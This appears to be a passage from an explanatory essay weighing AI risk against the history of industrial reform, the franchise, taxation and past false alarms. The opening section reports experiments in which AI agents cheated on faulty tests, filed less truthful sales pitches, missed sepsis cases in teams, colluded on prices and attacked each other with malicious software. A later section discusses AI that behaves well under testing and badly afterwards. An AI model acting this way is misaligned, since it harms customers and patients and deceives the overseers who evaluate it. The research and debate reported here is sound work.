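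The source of the fault matters little to someone deciding whether to hand a department over to today's agents. It matters more for predictions about future agents, because developers may be able to train a copied habit out of them. Differences between models suggest that they sometimes can. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. In the study by Shen and colleagues, replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethical gap between teams and single agents in the consulting and sepsis tasks, but not in the news task. The GPT models mostly had no such gap.

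Anthropic told three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about each other. They all assumed sabotage and began locking each other out with malicious software. Runs with the older models usually ended by force or never settled, but 98 per cent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

These differences count against the strongest version of the structural argument, in which the outcome is the same whoever takes part. Critch's friends end up at the restaurant no matter who leads, but a group of Opus 5.5 agents doesn't end up cheating as a group of OpenAI's agents does. One reply is that competition would decide which agents firms use. In two of these studies bad behaviour brought a slight advantage, since the less truthful pitches sold better and the groups that interfered with each other's jobs got more valuable work done. A firm under competitive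 pressure might therefore choose agents that behave badly, unless customers or courts punished it for doing so.

### From teams to an economy

None of these researchers gave the same tasks to groups of people, so the experiments can't show whether agents are worse than the clerks and salesmen they might replace. A human team told to meet two incompatible targets could well have missed as many sepsis cases. The results do undermine one reason for optimism, the assumption that an organisation of well-behaved agents will behave well.

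These studies are more informative about the inside of a firm than about an economy. A firm that uses a team of agents can appoint a safety lead, decide who sees which records and rerun the job if it goes wrong. Most of the successful remedies were ordinary management techniques like these, but somebody with authority over every agent had to impose them. Nobody has that authority over the agents of a thousand separate firms, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may not have a leader available. Even the law on price-fixing may not help, because it targets agreements between people, and the pricing agents needed no agreement.

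The experiments also leave out conditions that the argument about gradual disempowerment depends on. The agents owned nothing and couldn't go bankrupt, and nobody outside the experiment relied on them for food or wages. The researchers wrote the rules and could end any run at any time. Agents did chase bad rewards, which gives some support to G4, but no experiment tested whether people could still correct a group of agents after coming to depend on it.

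## How did societies adjust to earlier machines, and would the same means work with AI?

Industrial societies adjusted partly through markets, which eventually raised wages and created new work, and partly through politics, which shortened hours, legalised unions and supported people who couldn't earn. Historians disagree about how much each contributed. Many of the political reforms came when workers could threaten people who needed them, so similar reforms might be harder to win if AI makes workers less needed.

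### The Factory Acts

The first British law on factory children, passed in 1802, was meant to protect orphans apprenticed to mills. According to the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle, an Act of 1819 set a minimum age of nine in cotton mills and a maximum day of twelve hours. These early laws had little effect because nobody had the job of enforcing them. Parliament created paid inspectors in 1833, 31 years after the first law, and limited women and children to ten hours of work a day in 1847, 45 years after it.

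According to UK Parliament's history of the 1833 Act, the law resulted from a humanitarian campaign led by the MPs Anthony Ashley-Cooper and Michael Sadler, with support from some manufacturers. Official inquiries published details of how factories mistreated children. Many adult workers joined the campaign too, since mills could hardly run without children and limiting children's hours would probably shorten the adults' working day.

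The economist Clark Nardinelli attributed the end of child labour mainly to markets. Cafe Hayek (2023) quotes his conclusion that new technology reduced the demand for children's work and rising incomes reduced the supply. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) adds that early mills hired children partly because adults who had never worked in a factory weren't very productive there. As experienced adults became available, children's share of the workforce fell, and much of this decline happened before factory inspectors arrived.

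But the figures Tuttle reports also show that the share of mill workers under 13 fell suddenly, from 13.4 per cent in 1835 to 4.7 per cent in 1838. Nardinelli himself noted in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980) that inspectors began enforcing the law only after the 1835 count. Incomes can't have risen enough in three years to explain the drop, though some parents probably lied about their children's ages, which would make it look larger than it was. The share climbed back to 10.4 per cent by 1869, so Nardinelli seems right that the Acts didn't cause the long-term decline. They did improve conditions for the children who stayed. An Act of 1844 limited children to six and a half hours' work a day, with three hours of schooling, according to UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation*.

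Humphries (2000), in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, doubts that a model of individuals making sensible choices fits decisions to send young children into mills. A nine-year-old did not choose between the mill and school, and a parent who needed the child's wages had little choice either.

Markets deserve more of the credit for incomes, but both sides in the debate over Engels' pause accept that wages were slow to rise. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of city life. He found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

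### Unions and the vote

Strikes gave British workers a way to cost an employer money without breaking his machines, and votes helped them keep that power. Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824 but restricted strikes again the next year. Unions got secure legal status only in 1871, and the right to picket peacefully in 1875, after many urban workers had gained the vote. In 1901 the Law Lords let a railway company recover its losses from a union that had supported a strike. Parliament reversed this in 1906, soon after the new Labour party had won 29 seats.

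Britain extended the vote in stages. The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote. The Act of 1867 raised it from 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and another in 1884 doubled it. Women could not vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the threat of revolution was the main pressure to extend the vote. In 1831, after two decades that included the Luddite attacks and the Swing riots, the British prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came shortly before the second Reform Act.

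Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich gave up power instead of just handing out money because workers wouldn't have believed a promise to keep paying. Suppose a worker has £10 a year, and taxes on the rich could add at most £5. A revolution would leave him with £13 a year, allowing for the wealth destroyed in the fighting. He can revolt only in certain years, such as during a slump, so the rich have a reason to pay him only in those years. If he gets the vote, he can collect the £5 every year.

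| Years in which revolt is possible | Most he could average without the vote | What the rich do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | £10.50 | Give him the vote, because he would otherwise revolt |
| 8 in 10 | £14 | Keep power and pay him when he is dangerous |
| None | £10 | Keep power and pay him nothing |

Surprisingly, workers who can threaten revolution most of the time may be less likely to get the vote, because they can trust the rich to go on paying them. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains what happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Its rulers introduced social insurance in the 1880s but kept control of the government until 1918.

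They also consider whether politicians extended the vote to win elections. The 1867 Act is good evidence against this explanation. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed it, but it increased the electorate by 145 per cent in the towns and only 45 per cent in the counties, where the party was strong, and they lost the next election. The 1832 Act is harder for their own theory to explain, because it left out most of the people who might have revolted. They admit that in their basic model, giving the vote to only some of the poor would achieve nothing unless those voters became the majority.

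After the later Acts, the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900, and taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. But the vote does not guarantee redistribution. In later work, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues concluded that democracy's effects on inequality are ambiguous.

### Insurance and company law

Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and national health and unemployment insurance in 1911, a hundred years after the Luddites began breaking frames. By then working men were a large part of the electorate, and both main parties had to compete with Labour for their votes. German workers had less political power but had received insurance about 25 years earlier, from a chancellor who wanted to keep them away from the socialists.

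Company law responded to investors and lenders. After a series of frauds, an Act of 1844 required registered companies to publish audited accounts. In 1855 Parliament limited shareholders' losses to what they had invested, which made it easier for companies to raise money. It dropped the compulsory audit the next year and restored it for companies in general only in 1900. Investors and lenders had influence because they could withhold their money, and that would still be true if companies no longer needed workers. An AI company with no employees might therefore remain answerable to its shareholders and almost nobody else.

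### What leverage would people have without work?

The argument about gradual disempowerment implies that strikes and military service would be the first forms of leverage people lost, once employers and armies no longer needed them. Military service has been powerful leverage in the past. Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men in 1918, after millions had served in the war, and mutinies helped to bring down the German monarchy that year. Revolt would also become harder if machines replaced soldiers who might refuse to fire. People could still cut power lines to data centres, but a government with automated police might be able to prevent that.

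People would still have the vote in law, but perhaps not in practice. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote away, because it is hard to exclude people who have already organised. It is hard largely because of the other kinds of leverage. They date universal male suffrage in France to 1849, but a law of 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in 1851. If revolt were never possible, as in the last row of the table, the rich would have no reason to extend the vote and little reason to leave it in place.

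This may be too pessimistic, because people with no leverage have sometimes won protection. Child workers couldn't vote, and Tuttle notes that employers liked them partly because they were unlikely to form unions. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women gained the vote mostly because social attitudes had changed. But both groups had allies who could already vote, strike or sit in Parliament. If AI removed almost everybody's leverage, people would depend on the conscience of whoever controlled the machines. They would be safer if they had secured their rights while employers and armies still needed them.

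### Leo XIII and Leo XIV

In his 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII based his case for workers partly on conscience, telling owners that it was wrong to make a profit "out of the need of another". He held that a wage must be enough for a frugal worker to live on, even if the worker had agreed to less out of desperation. Leo also asked states to give wage-earners special protection, prevent strikes by removing their causes, and let workers form associations. He wanted the law to help as many people as possible to own property, and he opposed taxes heavy enough to take it away.

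Leo gave several reasons for this. One was that "it is only by the labor of working men that States grow rich", so workers deserved a share of what they produced. Full automation would make that claim false. Another was that everyone has a right to obtain what they need to live, and the poor can do so only by working. This right would still hold under full automation, but it would require a different remedy, because a fair wage doesn't help someone nobody will hire. Leo's proposal to spread ownership would then matter more than his rule about wages.

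Leo XIV applied the same tradition to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical about protecting the human person. A duty to protect people because they are people doesn't depend on whether they are useful. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that October that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, which implies that owners should stay answerable for what their systems do. He wanted people to oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. Leo XIII had mostly addressed what a state should do for its own workers, but Leo XIV said the world especially needed international institutions to put known principles into practice.

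### Taxes, incomes and bargaining

Proposals for a robot tax start from the fact that governments usually tax wages more heavily than machines, which gives employers a reason to automate even when the machine is no better than the worker. Older proposals would charge firms that automate and lay people off, or stop them deducting the cost of the machines from their taxable profits. *Position* instead proposes a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI models process. If a customer's bill came to $1 and the rate were 10 per cent, the AI company would owe the government 10 cents.

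The case for finding a new source of revenue is strong, because taxes on wages would raise much less if labour's share of income fell. The paper cites a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing wages, *L*/(1 + *εL*), where *L* is labour's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly taxable earnings shrink as the tax rate rises. If *ε* is 1, the limit is 37.5 per cent of national income when labour's share is 60 per cent, and about 9 per cent when labour's share is 10 per cent.

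However, the proposed tax would apply only to AI services sold to final consumers. An insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay nothing, as a business customer, and would still have a tax reason to automate. This exemption avoids discouraging investment, but it gives up the main purpose of the older robot tax. Companies that ran freely available models on their own computers could also avoid the tax unless governments could monitor them.

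One use for the money is a guaranteed income, which "The Triple Revolution" proposed in 1964. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how they would respond to one. Most workers would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. This share was similar among low and high earners. The answers are hypothetical, and choosing to leave a job is different from losing it, but they suggest that a guaranteed income would suit most people financially and leave a substantial minority without something they valued. Like the temporary payments in the table, its security would depend on the recipients' power to defend it.

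Workers can also bargain over AI directly. In 2023 Hollywood writers struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't require a writer to use AI. Unlike the Nottinghamshire knitters, they had a strike fund and a legal right to strike. But the studios settled because they still needed people to write scripts, and a union that waited until its members were replaceable would have little bargaining power.

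### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, according to the text reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

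The Staffordshire potters gave Parliament the same reason in 1863 when they asked for a law on children's hours. But the potters owned their firms, and one Parliament could bind them all. The people who signed the letter are employees. They have influence because AI companies still depend on a fairly small number of researchers, who could refuse to work on something they thought was dangerous. They have a good reason to ask now, because they would lose that influence if AI could do the research itself, which is the development they want to be able to slow down.

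### If development moves abroad

Ricardo warned that capital would go abroad if Britain discouraged machines, and opponents of the Factory Acts said much the same about shorter hours. But Britain remained the leading exporter of cotton cloth for decades after 1847. It could safely regulate before other countries did because its industry was far ahead and the cost of the new rules was modest. A country only slightly ahead in AI, or one that wanted a long halt, would be taking a greater risk.

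Competition between states delayed child labor reform in the United States, where each state could set its own rules. According to the Boston Fed's *Eliminating Child Labor*, many southerners saw federal limits as an attempt by the richer North to hold back their development. Congress passed a federal law in 1916, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later, and lasting national limits came only in 1938. A common authority solved the problem of competition between states, but no such authority exists over the countries developing AI.

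Countries have sometimes regulated an industry by agreement with one another. White phosphorus, once a common ingredient in matches, caused a disease that destroyed match-workers' jaws, but safer matches cost more to make. In 1906 several European governments agreed at Bern to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Any customs officer could have a match tested, and a manufacturer who moved abroad couldn't sell his matches in the countries that had joined the ban.

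A token tax could work in a similar way, because the company would owe it in the customer's country, even if the computers were elsewhere. But powerful countries may object. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed its digital companies, and *Position* suggests that a group of countries as large as the European Union could resist such pressure better than a single country.

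Market access would be much less useful for slowing development. A government could ban a foreign model from its market, but the country that built it could still use it for weapons or to design the next model. An agreement to slow development would need inspectors who could detect large training runs and automated research inside other countries. Notebookcheck stresses that the signatories want a slowdown that others can verify. The agreement would also have to include every country close to the frontier and penalise cheating enough to outweigh its advantage. Governments can already stop a company within their reach. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks in 2026 because of American export controls. Governments have less experience of proving to a rival government that they have stopped development.

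## Does a long record of false alarms count against AI risk?

People have predicted disaster from new machines for more than two hundred years, and most of the disasters never happened. This record is evidence against predictions of permanent mass unemployment, which people have made many times and which have had plenty of time to come true. It is much weaker evidence against warnings that people could lose control of AI, because no earlier machine was capable enough to test them.

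### Why people might be alarmed anyway

In their post for LSE, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth write that over the last two centuries living standards rose and most predictions of calamity failed. They also note that people have feared opposite things. Critics of the first factories objected that independent artisans now had to keep fixed hours and pay fines for breaking the rules, while critics of the gig economy object that work has become too uncertain. People have complained both about gaining a fixed routine and about losing one, so some of the complaint is probably about change itself.

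Other writers apply the lesson to AI in general. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) argues that technology has historically made lives better. Shermer (2026), in *AI Apocalypse Redux*, asks why people keep predicting an imminent doomsday that never comes.

The strongest version of this argument explains why new machines alarm people. People can easily see the jobs a machine removes but not the ones it will create, and frightening forecasts get more attention than calm ones. Both are true whether or not the machine is dangerous. People would therefore warn about AI even if it were safe, so the mere fact that they are warning is no reason to think it is unsafe.

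### Coffee, tobacco and lead

In 2024, Scott Alexander criticized a cruder version of this argument on Astral Codex Ten, after someone had cited old fears about coffee as a reason not to worry about AI. He replied that one could just as easily cite tobacco or leaded petrol, which people didn't worry about enough until they had done enormous harm. Anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one, so a single example shows only that there has been at least one. To conclude more, he argued, one would have to show that people panic over nothing more often than they ignore real dangers, and he doubted that anyone had shown this or could.

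Alexander admitted that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. The example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't show that superintelligent AI is possible.

The reply works well against the coffee example but less well against Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, who followed the same few fears through two centuries instead of picking one convenient example. Tobacco and lead are also odd examples to choose, because too few people were alarmed about them. They show that a lack of alarm doesn't make something safe, but not that alarm is a good sign of danger, which is what the two sides disagree about.

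### How much an alarm should change your mind

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous. Before hearing any warnings, you would give a new one a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. How much a warning should change that estimate depends on how often people raise the alarm about dangerous technologies and about safe ones.

| Dangerous technologies that cause alarm | Harmless technologies that cause alarm | Chance of danger after an alarm |
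|---|---|---|
| 90% (45 of 50) | 50% (475 of 950) | 8.7% |
| 90% (45 of 50) | 90% (855 of 950) | 5% |
| 40% (20 of 50) | 50% (475 of 950) | 4% |

In the first row, 520 technologies cause alarm and 45 of them are dangerous, so an alarm should raise your estimate to about 8.7 per cent. In the second row, people panic about nearly everything, so their alarm is no more informative than the executives' fear in Chiang's argument, and your estimate should stay at 5 per cent. Showing that an alarm is worthless only returns you to the estimate you would have made without it, though people who say "they said that about the power loom too" often want a much lower one.

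The exception is the last row, where people are more likely to fear harmless technologies than dangerous ones, so an alarm is slight evidence of safety. This could happen if strange machines frightened people more than familiar products that slowly poisoned them. If Alexander's examples of tobacco and lead were typical, they would support the people he was arguing with.

All three rows leave out the reasons that come with most warnings. The history of false alarms is most useful to people who can't judge those reasons for themselves.

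### Estimating the risk of something that has never happened

The 5 per cent in the example was invented. One way to get a real figure is to count how often past technologies have caused disasters and apply the rule of succession, a formula worked out by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you start with no idea how common something is, and then see it happen *k* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten technologies without a disaster, the chance that the next one causes a disaster is 1/12, or about 8 per cent. After fifty, it is 1/52, or about 2 per cent.

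Whether history contains ten cases or fifty depends partly on how they are counted, since the wide stocking frame, the shearing frame and the power loom could be three inventions or one wave of textile machinery. The result also depends on what "no idea" means. Laplace treated every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, gave more weight to frequencies near 0 or 100 per cent, which lowers the figures to 4.5 per cent for ten cases and 1 per cent for fifty.

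A short record can't prove that a risk is tiny. By Laplace's rule of succession, it would take 998 safe technologies to bring the estimated chance that the next one causes a catastrophe down to one in a thousand. Even if each of fifty inventions had carried a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the chance of getting through all fifty safely would still have been about one in thirteen.

A stocking frame has no way to wipe out humanity, and we can know that without the formula. Stocking frames therefore shouldn't be on a list used to estimate the risk of extinction. Adding more looms makes the fraction smaller but adds no information about machines that could cause extinction.

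### Looms, weapons or a new species

Freitas-Groff collected estimates from several reference classes, groups of past events that one might compare with the arrival of AI far more capable than people. Some figures for a fifty-year period are below. The averages give less weight to comparisons he found less convincing.

| Compared with | What the figure measures | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
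| Known threats such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| A new and much more capable species | Share of other species that it drives extinct | 6.7% | 0–67% |

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the figures in the middle row come largely from the starting assumption. Across all of Freitas-Groff's comparisons and ways of combining them, the estimated chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this method "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replied that people can at least see which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The high estimates depend mostly on what humans have done to other animals.

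New weapons are a different case, because many fears about them came true. Terrorists did use dynamite, and atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people within months of the first test. If AI is like a weapon, this history is good reason to expect people to do serious harm with it, but little reason to expect it to cause harm that nobody chose.

Which comparison fits depends on what AI systems turn out to be like. A loom does one job where its owner puts it, and a bomb goes off when a person decides to use it, but a new species pursues its own ends. People who expect AI systems to do the same consider the comparison with looms irrelevant, while those who doubt it say this of the comparison with mammoths. The disagreement over which comparison to use is therefore mostly the disagreement over T3 and T4 in the takeover argument.

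Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found something similar when they used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on a popular podcast. In 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen, and rarely about present facts.

Someone who is unsure which comparison fits can divide their confidence between them. They might give 90 per cent to looms, which carry no risk of extinction, and 10 per cent to the new species, for which Freitas-Groff's average is 6.7 per cent. Their estimate of the risk is then about 0.7 per cent, all of it from the comparison they think is probably wrong. Past false alarms about looms can make someone more confident that AI is harmless only if they already think it resembles a loom.

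### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no reference class is close enough to support a numerical estimate of existential risk from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that we can't use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Their better-known essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), instead uses history to predict how quickly AI will change society.

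Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both benefits and harms come mainly from putting AI to use, so slow adoption gives people time to adjust.

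This argument is better than a list of false alarms because it explains why the change should be slow. It is consistent to use history to judge how fast technologies spread while refusing to use it to judge the risk of extinction. Electricity, computers and the internet are good examples of how technologies spread, but there is no example of a technology that ended humanity.

But slow adoption mainly supports their claim about jobs. In a 2025 post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, and that someone could accept one without the other. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a follow-up essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. An AI company that uses its own systems for research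 doesn't have to wait for customers to reorganise their work either.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety comes partly from organisations testing a system on small jobs before trusting it with large ones. A robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them as quickly as possible will be withdrawn long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to Wiener's worry about machines that take orders literally, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. They may be right, but the history of electricity is no evidence for it, because electric motors don't behave differently when they are being inspected.

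### Alarms that only look false

Whether a warning was wrong depends on what it claimed. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further measurements ruled this out. The astronomers had made no mistake, since the asteroid should miss in about 49 out of 50 such cases. Carlsmith's first estimate for the takeover argument was about 5 per cent. Even if every 5 per cent warning were perfectly calibrated, about 19 out of 20 would look like false alarms afterwards.

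Other warnings were partly right. Alexander notes that kings and queens feared people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and people did. The weavers were wrong if they expected machines to leave everyone poor for good, but they were right about their own trade, and wages took longer than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Scoring each fear as simply true or false would misclassify the weavers. This matters most for jobs, because a forecast of unemployment can come true for one trade or one generation. A warning of extinction can't be partly right in this way, though smaller failures of control could still show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

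Some harms failed to appear because people acted on the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor cite American steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, where firms competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. In the early years of the internet, self-copying programs called worms did billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds brought down large shopping sites. Developers responded by testing and repairing software more quickly and by paying people who reported faults. Today's internet is therefore not evidence that the worry about worms was foolish.

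Suppose ten alarms were followed by no disasters, but four would have been if nobody had responded. By Laplace's rule, the chance of disaster after the next alarm is 1/12 if people respond as they did before, and (4 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 5/12, if they stop responding. People who cite the good record as a reason to ignore the next warning are relying on the 1/12 estimate, which applies only if people keep responding.

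This reasoning could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence that the response prevented the harm. The reforms that shortened children's hours in the mills meet that standard at least in part. "The Triple Revolution" warned of mass unemployment and proposed a guaranteed income, but the unemployment didn't come even though nobody adopted the proposal. In the 1990s, American officials restricted encryption software for fear that criminals would hide behind it. Those restrictions don't meet the standard either, because the government later dropped most of them and encryption became the basis of online banking.

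Responding in time is harder when the damage is permanent. Governments can help people after they lose their jobs, and often have. Koçak and colleagues contrast two podcast guests on this point. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that throughout history people have found countermeasures to each new technology, in a game of cat and mouse. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, answered that extinction gives people no second chance. LeCun's history is accurate, but it consists of cases in which people could recover from early failures.

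Extinction also leaves nobody to record it. If the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets invented ten technologies, and every invention carried a 5 per cent risk of extinction, about 599 planets would still be inhabited afterwards. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, about 990 would be. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would report that all ten alarms were false. Philosophers disagree about whether your own survival is evidence that the risk was low. Even if it is, someone who began by thinking the two levels of risk equally likely should end up only about 62 per cent confident in the lower one.

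This problem doesn't affect the record on jobs or on a loss of control that people survive, because people would still be around to record what happened. For extinction, the best substitute is to study smaller accidents. Astronomers can estimate how often huge asteroids strike because they have seen thousands of small ones and the same physics applies to both. Freitas-Groff tried this with serious incidents involving AI, extrapolating to one that killed eight billion people, and got an average of 0.07 per cent. He called the method tenuous, since nobody knows whether small AI failures and very large ones have the same causes.

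### Two very different records

Writers often use the record on jobs to answer worries about other dangers. The Washington Examiner column *AI is going to be wonderful* argues that every earlier advance improved people's lives despite warnings of mass unemployment. It sets aside the question of whether AI might exterminate us, calls this "quite an omission, admittedly", and then dismisses the idea as science fiction. The history of employment supports the column's claim about earlier advances, but the column offers no historical evidence for dismissing the risk of extermination.

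Past forecasts about jobs can be checked against what happened. Wiener in 1949, the alarmed writers of the early 1960s and the union leader whom Rifkin quoted in 1995 all said roughly what would happen and when, and employment statistics later showed that they were wrong. These failures are a good reason to distrust the next person who gives a date for the end of work. They are weaker evidence against the claim that work would become scarce if machines could do everything, because machines have never been able to do everything and so the claim has not been tested.

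Warnings about losing control have hardly been tested. Butler, Turing, Good and Vinge all described what would follow once machines became capable enough, and their warnings can't be confirmed or refuted before then. Butler and Turing gave no firm date. Good thought in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't test his claims about what the machine would do. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, so his forecast still has a few years to run.

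People who kept expecting thinking machines within a generation deserve less trust about dates. Critics can also fairly complain that a warning nobody can test is easy to repeat forever, but this complaint weakens as AI improves, because more capable systems make the warnings easier to test.

Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, uses the record of past predictions to argue for taking AI risk seriously. The Dutch historian used to agree with critics who called AI a con or a bubble. He now points out that they have been wrong about its progress for a decade, while the people who warned of catastrophe have been right. That is a good reason to take the second group seriously about what AI will soon be able to do, but a poor reason to trust them about how it will affect society. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor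 call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that he was mostly wrong about its effects on society, as he has conceded. Bregman's two groups also leave out people like Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to keep improving quickly but don't expect a catastrophe.

Forecasters with excellent records don't settle the matter either. In a tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", chosen for their accuracy on other questions, was 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why past accuracy can't show which group is closer to the truth. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under one standard scoring method, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before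 there was a 95 per cent chance that the first had the better score. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as elections, whose answers were known within months.
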